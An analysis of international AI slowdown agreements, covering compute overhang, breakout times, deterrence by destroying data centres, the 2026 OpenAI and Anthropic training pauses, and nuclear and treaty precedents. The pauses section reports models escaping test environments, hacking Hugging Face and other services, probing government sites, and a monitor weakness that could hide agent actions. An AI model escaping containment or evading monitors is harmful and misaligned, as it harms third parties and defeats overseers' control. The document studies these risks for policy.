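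The two methods have different weaknesses. A government might find a way around the permission codes, but it could not hide that its data centres were in Mongolia. Kokotajlo wants any destruction to be far from either country's cities because missile strikes on data centres in Virginia could start a world war. Some readers doubted that Canadian voters would accept the arrangement. Kokotajlo replied that the planners are not committed to Canada, and that some countries would welcome the money and influence.

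Only data centres built after the deal would be at risk. Each country would also keep a reserve, roughly equal to what it had before the deal, that its rival could not destroy. If the parties destroyed everything else in 2033, they would be left with about a hundredth of the world's compute, and a surge would again take about a year. The surge could be faster, because destroying chips would not erase the better models and methods developed since 2030.

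The reserve would also change the balance between the two countries. Davidson gives these shares of the world's compute:

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Reserve | 80% | 8% | 12% |

Destroying the data centres would leave China with a tenth as much compute as the United States, down from more than half as much. This would punish China heavily even if the United States had broken the deal. If nobody destroyed anything, China would enter the race much closer to the United States than it was before the deal, and the best American algorithms would already be published. Davidson thinks China could then become dominant, but he still expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

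### Would anyone destroy them in time?

Davidson first doubts that inspectors would detect a surge in time. If a surge lasts two weeks and inspectors need several days to notice it, it may be half finished when they do. The violator could copy its new weights and methods to a safe place just before losing the data centres, giving it a head start in the next race. Millions of AI systems as capable as human experts could help it look for holes in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that AI developers everywhere build in safeguards against this use.

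Kokotajlo relies on publication to expose violations. Under Plan A, research data centres would post live logs of their activity for rival companies, foreign governments and independent scientists to check. That would be much faster than monthly visits by auditors, who might miss the significance of an experiment or accept a false explanation for it. Publication works well against a company that breaks the rules openly or disguises its work poorly, but much less well against one that has learned to falsify the logs, which is what worries Davidson.

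The other side would also have to agree on what it was seeing. One critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A doubted that any step in AI research is as unmistakable as a missile launch, a problem that also applies to deterrence by sabotage. The critic also objected that the plan has no procedure for settling a dispute before somebody destroys the data centres. One of the planners replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but that even the loose version is better than no deal.

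Destroying the data centres could also take too long. A violator might secretly disable the shutdown codes, disrupt the other side's military and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson would therefore keep each country's forces well away from its own sites. A third AI power would complicate the arrangement. If Europe put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could destroy all of them alone, and Europe and China could start a surge together that the United States could not stop. Kokotajlo recommends using both codes and vulnerable locations, in case one fails. He expects hard bargaining over who could destroy what, and thinks this could cause the arrangement to fall through.

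Davidson worries most about whether a government would go through with destroying a violator's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would strike back. Similarly, China would have a reason not to destroy American data centres, because it would then lose its own. The damage would be immediate and certain, and the violator might still be ahead afterwards. Davidson adds that the attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the violator could quickly rebuild. He notes that Nvidia persuaded the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the economy.

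Kokotajlo replies that destruction is supposed to do great economic harm, because otherwise governments would threaten it over tariffs. A government would use it only against something it feared more than economic ruin, such as a rival about to gain complete power over it. He concedes that if a new American president announced a safe route to superintelligence, other governments might be unsure and, in his words, "too chicken" to act. He considers even that outcome better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to study the risks.

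This is a reasonable defence of Plan A against having no agreement, but it doesn't show that Plan A is better than an agreement with fewer chips. The threat works when governments are frightened, but if they wrongly believe that a surge would be safe, the threat fails and the surge runs on 100 times as much compute as it would have had in 2030. Davidson suggests that as the overhang grows, highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres whenever they detect a violation, without waiting for people to decide. But a false alarm could wreck the world economy before anyone could stop it. The proposal would also require trusting AI with weapons before the research that Plan A is meant to make time for was finished.

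### Freezing chips instead of methods

Davidson proposes instead to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If the deal collapsed, the parties would have few extra chips. They could start making more, but a large data centre takes months to build and a chip industry takes years, so the fourth premise of the overhang argument would no longer hold for chips.

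He sees two main drawbacks. Larger models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language are probably easier to supervise than smaller, more efficient ones that reason in internal signals people can't read. Covert projects can also obtain better methods more easily than chips. To limit leaks, he would improve security and favour methods that work only at large scale or only on the legal projects' own hardware.

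Kokotajlo called this a "very reasonable alternative" and said he would be happy with it. He gave four reasons for preferring to let chips grow:

- Governments can destroy chips, but they can't make people forget an algorithm.
- New kinds of AI are more likely than larger versions of existing ones to defeat the techniques that keep AI under control.
- A safe method might need ten times as much compute as an unsafe one. A country whose stock of chips was growing could afford that within a year or two, while one with a fixed stock would go ten times slower.
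- More chips would bring more of AI's economic benefits.

The argument about destroying chips is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that someone would destroy them. Stored methods are permanent, but a violator without extra chips needs longer to exploit them. The argument about safe but inefficient methods is better because it gives a reason to have more compute, although it justifies building chips once such a method exists rather than years in advance.

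Davidson also argues that freezing chips first is more flexible. Governments that do so can build more later if they decide that new methods are too dangerous, while governments that start by building chips would have to destroy enormously valuable property to change course. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development altogether. This hope faces the same difficulty, because by the time that evidence arrived, a shutdown would mean giving up far more than it would today.

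### What each design leaves

The table below compares breakout times to superintelligence for a party that leaves the agreement openly and uses its declared chips. Under the table's assumptions, a surge would have taken 12 months when the agreement began, and ten times the compute makes a surge three to five times faster. For the design that freezes only chips, a further assumption is that each year of the agreement permits as much progress as one month at full speed.

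| Design | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Methods frozen, chips growing as in Plan A | 2 to 6 weeks | 14 hours to 5 days |
| The same, but rivals destroy the new data centres | Up to 12 months | Up to 12 months |
| Chips frozen, methods advancing slowly | 9 months | 2 months |
| Chips and methods both frozen | 12 months | 12 months |
| Chip production dismantled, existing chips kept | About 12 months | Longer, as chips fail |
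| Production and existing chips both dismantled | A decade or more | A decade or more |

If the other parties need six months to detect a violation and respond, freezing only chips would leave them enough time for about the first six years. After that, permitted progress would have brought everyone too close to superintelligence. Plan A's breakout times would be shorter than the table suggests, since the plan also lets AI advance to the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s.

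Freezing chips would still leave some overhang. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. If the agreement collapsed, a government could take over chips that had been doing other work. A project that quadrupled its compute this way would cut a 12-month surge to between four and a half and six months.

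Freezing both chips and methods avoids most of the overhang, but if the deal later collapses, the parties may have gained little from the time. This is Plan A's main objection to a full pause. The AI Futures Project saw something similar in roughly two of about ten role-playing exercises that began with a deal like Plan A. In those games, the governments restricted compute tightly without opening up the research, and made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the limits, development raced ahead, and misaligned AI took over. Two games are too few to estimate how likely this is, but they show why a freeze needs safety research that can continue under it.

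Dismantling production and existing chips gives by far the longest breakout time at declared sites, but it also makes hidden chips matter more. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be one chip in 2,000 if the world had 200 million, but one in ten if the parties had kept only a million. Under Plan A, governments could also let the legal projects advance a little faster whenever they feared that a covert project was catching up, which they could not do after a shutdown. Kokotajlo warns against going too fast even under Plan A, because a covert project would probably steal much of the progress.

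The more strongly research speed responds to compute, the greater the danger from an overhang and the smaller the danger from hidden chips. Kokotajlo points out that if a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years with very few chips, the largest companies could probably do it in a few months, which would make the present race more alarming too. With Davidson's fivefold figure, a covert project with one thirtieth of a leading company's chips would need about 11 years to make the progress of a one-year surge, if no new methods leaked to it. With Kokotajlo's threefold figure, it would need only five. A strong response to compute therefore favours freezing or dismantling chips, since the overhang would be large and covert projects would be slow. A weak response strengthens the case for Plan A, because the overhang would be smaller and the legal projects would have more reason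 to stay ahead of a hidden one.

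## What company pauses in 2026 showed about stopping and restarting

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their own training, OpenAI twice and Anthropic once, and then restarted most of it. In November, Anthropic also announced that it had postponed training its next model until January. These episodes are the closest thing to direct evidence of how long a developer needs to resume training.

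At the end of July, a public letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" had called for government support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert objected that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". The companies stopped particular kinds of work, so they did not have to measure the frontier.

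### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited form of code execution "fairly quickly" and then decided job by job what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it secured the training environments and extended its monitoring. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

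OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The company had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be able to plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets, and it wanted results from smaller runs before going ahead. It seems never to have published a restart date for the large run. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) says the pause lasted "a few weeks" and that OpenAI later released Astra even though outside testers could not tell whether it was safe.

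In the new monitoring, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

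OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. If half the chips in a cluster of 100,000 were doing monitored inference, the monitoring would need the equivalent of another 10,000 chips. Treaty inspectors could probably use much less compute, since they would recompute random samples rather than check every token. But they would also have to allow for an operator trying to deceive them, which OpenAI's system does not do.

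Detection can be slow even when the operator cooperates. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI stopped that run, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the wider halt to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. The company said it expected to need to pause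 again as AI develops.

Reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the first incident. The wider halt lasted about six days if it began on 25 September.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI resumed training after fixing these weaknesses and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it would not resume training the model that had escaped its restrictions.

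### Anthropic's pauses

On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed its summer pause, most of which was already over. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks, it also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models attempt tasks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by September, but some high-risk environments remained off. Fortune (2026) noted that both companies blamed their training environments for part of the trouble. This helps explain why they paused reinforcement learning and not all development.

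The November delay was different because no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company first wanted better alignment and better security for its weights. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

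*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, although Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. The company also suspended general releases of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026).

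Anthropic also introduced a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

### How quickly could they have resumed?

None of these pauses shows how fast a developer in a hurry could restart. OpenAI spent its 11 days in September finding and fixing security flaws, which a violator could skip. The companies had kept their chips, weights and staff, and much of their other work never stopped. For a developer in that position, 11 days is closer to an upper limit on the time needed to restart reinforcement learning than a typical figure.

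This fits the earlier estimate that such a developer would need one to six months to get beyond the old frontier. Most of that time would go to experiments and training, and very little to restarting the machines. The evidence is weaker for pretraining, because Anthropic's delayed run has not started yet. The pauses also provide little evidence about restarting after several years, when chips would have aged and people would have left.

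### Why six weeks could become two or three days

The AI Futures Project modelled how much Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. That is 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. A simplified calculation with round numbers shows how so much of the delay could disappear:

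1. Research continues while pretraining waits. If training efficiency improves threefold to sixfold a year, six weeks of progress makes the postponed run 14 to 23 percent more efficient.
2. A run that would have taken 90 days then takes 73 to 79 days to reach the same level. The new model arrives 25 to 31 days late instead of 42.
3. Meanwhile, the company's researchers keep using its existing models. They lose only the extra help that the new model would have given them.
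4. Suppose the new model would have made research 10 percent faster. The delay to any later, more dangerous model is then

days late × 0.1 ÷ 1.1

which comes to between 2.3 and 2.8 days.

The result depends heavily on the last step. If the new model would have made research 50 percent faster, the delay would be 8 to 10 days. The calculation also assumes the danger comes from a later model. If the postponed model were the first dangerous one, the danger would arrive 25 to 31 days late. Moving 100 people out of capabilities research should add to the delay, since the first step assumes research continues at full speed.

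The result is plausible because, by Kaplan's account of recent progress, the part of its work that Anthropic postponed mattered less than better algorithms. A treaty that banned large pretraining runs but allowed all other research might therefore delay dangerous AI by much less than the length of the ban, and the methods developed in the meantime would add to the overhang.

The 14-day wait is shorter than the pretraining delay but has a larger effect in the AI Futures Project's model:

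| Measure | Median delay to fully automated AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

This is probably because the wait applies to every new frontier model and directly limits how much AI speeds up AI research. Each model starts helping with research two weeks late, so its successor is finished later and must also wait. Lifland calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous because they apply it to every small improvement in a model. In practice, a company could release many small updates and argue that none of them advanced the frontier.

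### What the time bought

A pause that barely delays AI can still be useful if the company uses the time well. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. If the fixes prevent a theft of its weights, the benefit could be much larger than six weeks, since a thief would skip most of the time needed to catch up. The security improvements also remain after training restarts.

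Amodei considers a six-week pause a substantial sacrifice, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wrote that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as long that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little time relative to its closest rival.

The pauses also gave the companies practice. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly for this reason, and Anthropic could lengthen it later. OpenAI now has a procedure for stopping jobs and deciding which ones may restart, and an agreement could build on that. But competition discourages companies from following this example. 80,000 Hours notes that every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor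 releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would prefer the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first.

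The company pauses do little to settle this disagreement. They show that a leading developer can tolerate a pause of a few weeks in some of its work, but Lifland's proposal would stop nearly all of it for as long as the negotiations lasted.

### Who could check?

Outsiders learned about the pauses mainly from the companies themselves, often late:

| Pause | What happened | When the company disclosed it |
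|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks without some reinforcement learning | 18 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks without higher-risk environments | 1 September |
| OpenAI, September | Stopped from 20 September, restarted on 1 October | Wider halt on 25 September, restart on 23 October |
| Anthropic, pretraining | Start moved from November to January | 26 October, in its share prospectus |

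OpenAI announced its October restart 22 days after it happened. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete about three quarters of a 10^26 FLOP training run. The company had no duty to announce the restart sooner, but under an agreement that relied on this kind of disclosure, most of a month would pass before anyone began to respond.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical about Anthropic, arguing that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to post-training them, as it would have done anyway.

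The best evidence against this is the share prospectus, in which Anthropic told investors that it had delayed a new base model by "more than a month". A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something. But the prospectus does not show whether the delay cost Anthropic much. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

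Independent reviewers have had some access. To study how fast Anthropic was progressing, METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

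Both companies have promised to host outside evaluators and give them roughly the access an employee has. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully kept this promise, because they want to protect their intellectual property. If American companies hesitate to open their records to American evaluators, they will be much more reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors.

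### What does not carry over to states

The companies chose to stop and could restart whenever they were satisfied with their own repairs. A state that broke an agreement would have no reason to wait for better safeguards, so it could restart faster than OpenAI did. But restarting might take much longer if the state had complied with a strict agreement for years, especially if the parties had retired its training chips or its researchers had moved to other work.

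The pauses were also too narrow to show what a national halt would involve. OpenAI and Anthropic kept serving customers, and most of their researchers had other work to do. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, while it was postponing its next pretraining run. A government enforcing a full pause would have to stop work at several companies at once, including some that did not want to stop.

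The pauses also did not test whether outsiders could catch a developer that resumed in secret. The companies were looking for misbehaviour by their own models and had strong reasons to find it. OpenAI's staff can receive an alert and shut down a job within an hour because they control the computers. A government that suspected a violation in another country would not control the computers there.

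## Whether signatories stay ready to resume

OpenAI and Anthropic could restart within weeks because they had kept their staff, chips and weights. A state that signed a ten-year agreement would have to decide how much of this to keep. If it kept everything in working order, it could comply fully with the agreement and still leave it quickly. Nuclear testing is the best-documented precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop some or all of their tests in 1958 and again in 1963.

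### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in autumn 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They signed no treaty and allowed no inspections. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless the Western powers did so first, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. On 31 August 1961 he announced that the moratorium was over, and the Soviet Union exploded a bomb in the atmosphere the next day. By the end of October it had tested a bomb of about fifty megatons, more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

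The Soviet Union began preparing well before the announcement. At an American policy meeting recorded in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, the intelligence official Herbert Scoville estimated that Soviet work on logistics had begun in spring 1961 and that the heavy build-up in the far north had probably started in July. He thought Soviet scientists had worked vigorously on new designs since 1958.

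American scientists had also kept designing weapons during the moratorium. Time's *The Atom* reported that their laboratories had developed about 30 but had not fully tested them. In May 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, told the government that it could carry out a first underground explosion on ten weeks' notice. But it was not ready for a large series of atmospheric tests, and did not begin one until April 1962.

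| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design during the moratorium | Continued | Continued |
| Test sites and logistics | Preparations from spring 1961 | Nevada site quickly usable; Pacific expedition still to be organised |
| First test after the announcement | 1 day | About 2 weeks, underground |
| First tests of a large atmospheric series | 1 day | Nearly 8 months |

The Nevada test site allowed a quick start, but only with small explosions. Time reported in 1962 that larger ones required an expedition to the Pacific with 12,000 men, 100 planes and 40 ships. William Ogle, the expedition's scientific director, told the magazine that such an operation normally took two years to set up and that his team was "cutting corners right and left".

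The American delay came from having to prepare ships, sites and instruments rather than from a lack of scientific knowledge. The Soviet preparations broke no promise until the first explosion, so even a perfect system for detecting tests would have given no earlier warning. An AI agreement that prohibited only large training runs would have the same weakness, because a party could legally assemble the chips, data and staff for a run and would violate the agreement only when it started the run.

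### The readiness promised in 1963

In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, America's military leaders supported ratification on condition that the government adopted four safeguards:

1. An ambitious programme of underground tests.
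2. Modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists.
3. The facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly.
4. Better detection of foreign tests.

The third safeguard was a direct response to the Soviet test series of 1961. The Chiefs worried that the Soviet Union might abruptly abandon the treaty and begin another large series. They were less concerned about secret tests, which they expected to have a relatively minor effect on the military balance. Their most serious reservation was that "a euphoria in the West" would make the United States and its allies less vigilant. President Kennedy assured the Senate that the country would stay ready to test in the air and the sea, and a senator cited this assurance in the debate reproduced in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

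The government kept this promise but gradually spent less on it. In October 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department cut the readiness budget and accepted that resumption would take longer. They handed control of Johnston Atoll, a Pacific base for the tests, to the Air Force while keeping the right to return, and arranged to lend out facilities in Hawaii. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records that in 1977 the Chiefs still rated readiness adequate, but rated the underground tests and the laboratories only marginally adequate.

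The United States stopped underground testing as well in 1992. In its plan for the 2018 financial year, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which now runs the weapons laboratories, estimated that a simple underground test would take 6 to 10 months to prepare, a fully instrumented test 24 to 36 months, and a test to develop a new capability about five years. The first underground test of 1961 had taken two weeks. The comparison is loose, because the 1961 test followed months of planning and modern safety rules are stricter. Still, the United States had become much slower to resume testing, the one activity it no longer practised, even though it had continued to fund its laboratories generously.

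Neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again after 1963, though both kept the ability to resume. They had little reason to use it, since they could develop most of the weapons they wanted through underground testing. Most American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. The case shows that a country can stay ready to resume and still comply when permitted work meets most of its needs. A strict cap on AI training would leave its parties with a much poorer substitute for the training it prohibited.

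### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further and banned the development, production and stockpiling of an entire class of weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially worked on vaccines and other medicines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

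In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, twenty years after the treaty opened for signature.

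The Soviet programme was easy to hide because the same fermenters and microbiologists can produce vaccines or weapons. Data centres and AI researchers are just as versatile. However, the Soviet Union hid its programme from countries that had no right to inspect it, so its success in doing so is mainly evidence against treaties without inspections. Some Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating, and there were no inspectors to show them otherwise.

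### Do treaties constrain states or attract those that would comply anyway?

The United States did comply with the convention, but President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. Its compliance is therefore weak evidence that the treaty changed anything. The same problem affects every statistic about treaties, because governments choose which ones to sign:

difference between signatories and others = effect of the treaty + difference that existed anyway

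von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to separate the two parts for a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict ordinary international payments, such as those for imports. Her data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 percent of the years observed and non-signatories in 76 percent, a difference of 50 percentage points. Beth Simmons had estimated in 2000 that the commitment itself made restrictions up to 27 points less likely, after allowing for economic conditions.

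Von Stein noticed that most of the change came too early for signing to have caused it. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF usually encouraged governments to sign once they had removed their restrictions, so signing was partly a reward for doing so.

Some reasons for signing, such as a government's belief in free markets, are difficult to measure. To allow for unmeasured causes that affect both signing and behaviour, Von Stein estimated three equations together: one for which countries sign, one for whether signatories restrict payments, and one for whether non-signatories do. She then compared how an average non-signatory behaved with how it would have behaved if it had signed. Signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had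 almost no effect from the second year on. By her calculation, selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect estimated with the standard method.

In the same issue of the journal, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain its signatories. A government that expects to comply is more likely to sign, but once it has signed, breaking the treaty when compliance becomes inconvenient would damage its reputation. They also argued that von Stein's method would not give the right answer even with unlimited data. When they switched off the selection effect in her model, the estimate for the first year rose only from about 10 to 14 points. Most of the gap between her results and the earlier ones came from other modeling choices, such as how to account for the time since a country's last restriction.

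Simmons and Hopkins instead matched countries that signed with very similar ones that did not. They compared six-year periods, matching on the number of restrictions in the four years before signing and on the estimated likelihood of signing. They found matches for 42 to 47 of 66 signatories. In the year after signing, the commitment reduced the chance of restrictions by 24.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1). They accounted for signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital, but matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured.

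Their result supports a real effect, but the interval is wide, and von Stein's figure of 13 points falls well within it. Both sides accept that signatories differ from other countries before they sign, so they disagree mostly about how large and lasting the effect is.

A rule about payments also differs greatly from a limit on weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) studied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year, then compared members with non-members that had been similarly likely to join. For countries at high risk of seeking a bomb, membership reduced the chance of pursuing one from 6.65 to 1.14 percent a year. At those rates, about half of the high-risk non-members would start a weapons programme within a decade, compared with 11 percent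 of the high-risk members.

| Study | Method | Estimated effect of the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons (2000) | Controls for measured economic conditions | Restrictions up to 27 points less likely |
| von Stein | Model that includes unmeasured reasons for signing | 13 points in the first year, almost nothing later |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matching of similar countries | 24 points in the year after signing |
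| Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) | Matching by likelihood of ratifying | Pursuit of nuclear weapons falls from 6.65 to 1.14 percent a year |

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical estimate so far, but says the question will probably never be settled. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide its intentions, so researchers cannot be sure that the matched countries had similar ones. However, an unmeasured difference would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. Of 13 statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

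Treaties as a whole have a poorer record. In Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, a researcher who helped write a review of 224 studies concludes that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Trade and finance agreements were the main exception, so the IMF evidence may be too encouraging for an AI agreement.

For an AI agreement, the risk of a later change of government may matter more than the average effect. Von Stein concludes that a commitment does little by itself to constrain a country once the conditions that led it to sign have changed. Over ten years, the United States will hold at least two presidential elections. A president who regretted the agreement would inherit whatever readiness to resume training earlier governments had kept, and a long breakout time would restrain that president more reliably than the commitment itself.

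Von Stein's findings also suggest that governments that intend to break the rules are less likely to join an agreement if joining is burdensome only for them. An AI agreement could screen out some of these governments by requiring each party to register its chips and admit inspectors before it receives any benefit. MIRI's draft instead gives parties until 120 days after the agreement takes effect.

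### What a party could legally keep

An agreement that restricted only training runs would leave nearly every ingredient of a run legal.

| What a party keeps | What happens to it over time | How a treaty could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and powered data centres | Chips age and fail, but buildings and power supplies last | Cap production, retire training chips |
| Researchers and engineers | People leave and lose practice | Restrict what they work on, interview them |
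| Permitted research | Accumulates and shortens breakout time | Ban some topics, limit the size of experiments |
| Stored weights and checkpoints | Files last, but become outdated as methods improve | Require deletion, which inspectors cannot confirm |
| Training data, tasks and plans | Data last, plans go out of date | Very little |

Readiness to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere decayed because it had no other use. The United States had to pay for empty bases and idle equipment every year, and that budget was easy to cut. Most AI readiness would pay for itself. Data centres would keep earning money by running permitted models, the engineers who maintained them would stay in practice, and companies would replace failed chips if the agreement let them. A government could therefore stay ready to resume training without a dedicated programme that a parliament might cut or an inspector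 might question.

Staff skills would probably decay fastest. If 15 percent of a frontier training team left for other work each year and nobody replaced them, 44 percent would remain after five years and 20 percent after ten. Written records and AI assistants could preserve much of what the departing staff knew. Companies could also keep their teams in practice with small permitted runs, though the United States' experience after it stopped nuclear testing in 1992 suggests that teams would still forget how to do full-scale work.

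This decay would be dangerous if it affected only the parties that complied. In July 1978, a paper prepared for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the Soviet Union could hold tests too small for foreign sensors to detect, so Soviet designers would keep their skills while American designers lost theirs. A covert project that trained only modest models could likewise preserve its staff's skills. Even if it produced nothing dangerous during the agreement, its owner would be able to resume much faster when the agreement ended.

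The earlier estimates of breakout time suggest that chips are most worth limiting, because losing them delays a violator far more than losing model weights. Chips are also much easier to count than files or ideas. Limits on chips therefore have the best chance of reducing readiness, just as sealing centrifuges reduced it in Iran.

Some treaties have increased readiness. Kaplow points out in *Signing Away the Bomb* that the NPT has helped foster nuclear latency, the ability of a state without a bomb to build one fairly quickly. The treaty entitles members to civilian nuclear technology, some of which also brings them closer to a weapon. An AI agreement that rewarded members with chips or published methods, as Plan A would, could have a similar effect.

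### Leaving lawfully

A party that wants to resume training may not need to cheat, because most arms treaties let members leave. Finke reviewed the exit rules of weapons and environmental treaties. The rules mostly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave, and Finke found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
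|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Test ban treaty, 1963 | Unlimited | 3 months | Neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, later made unlimited | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
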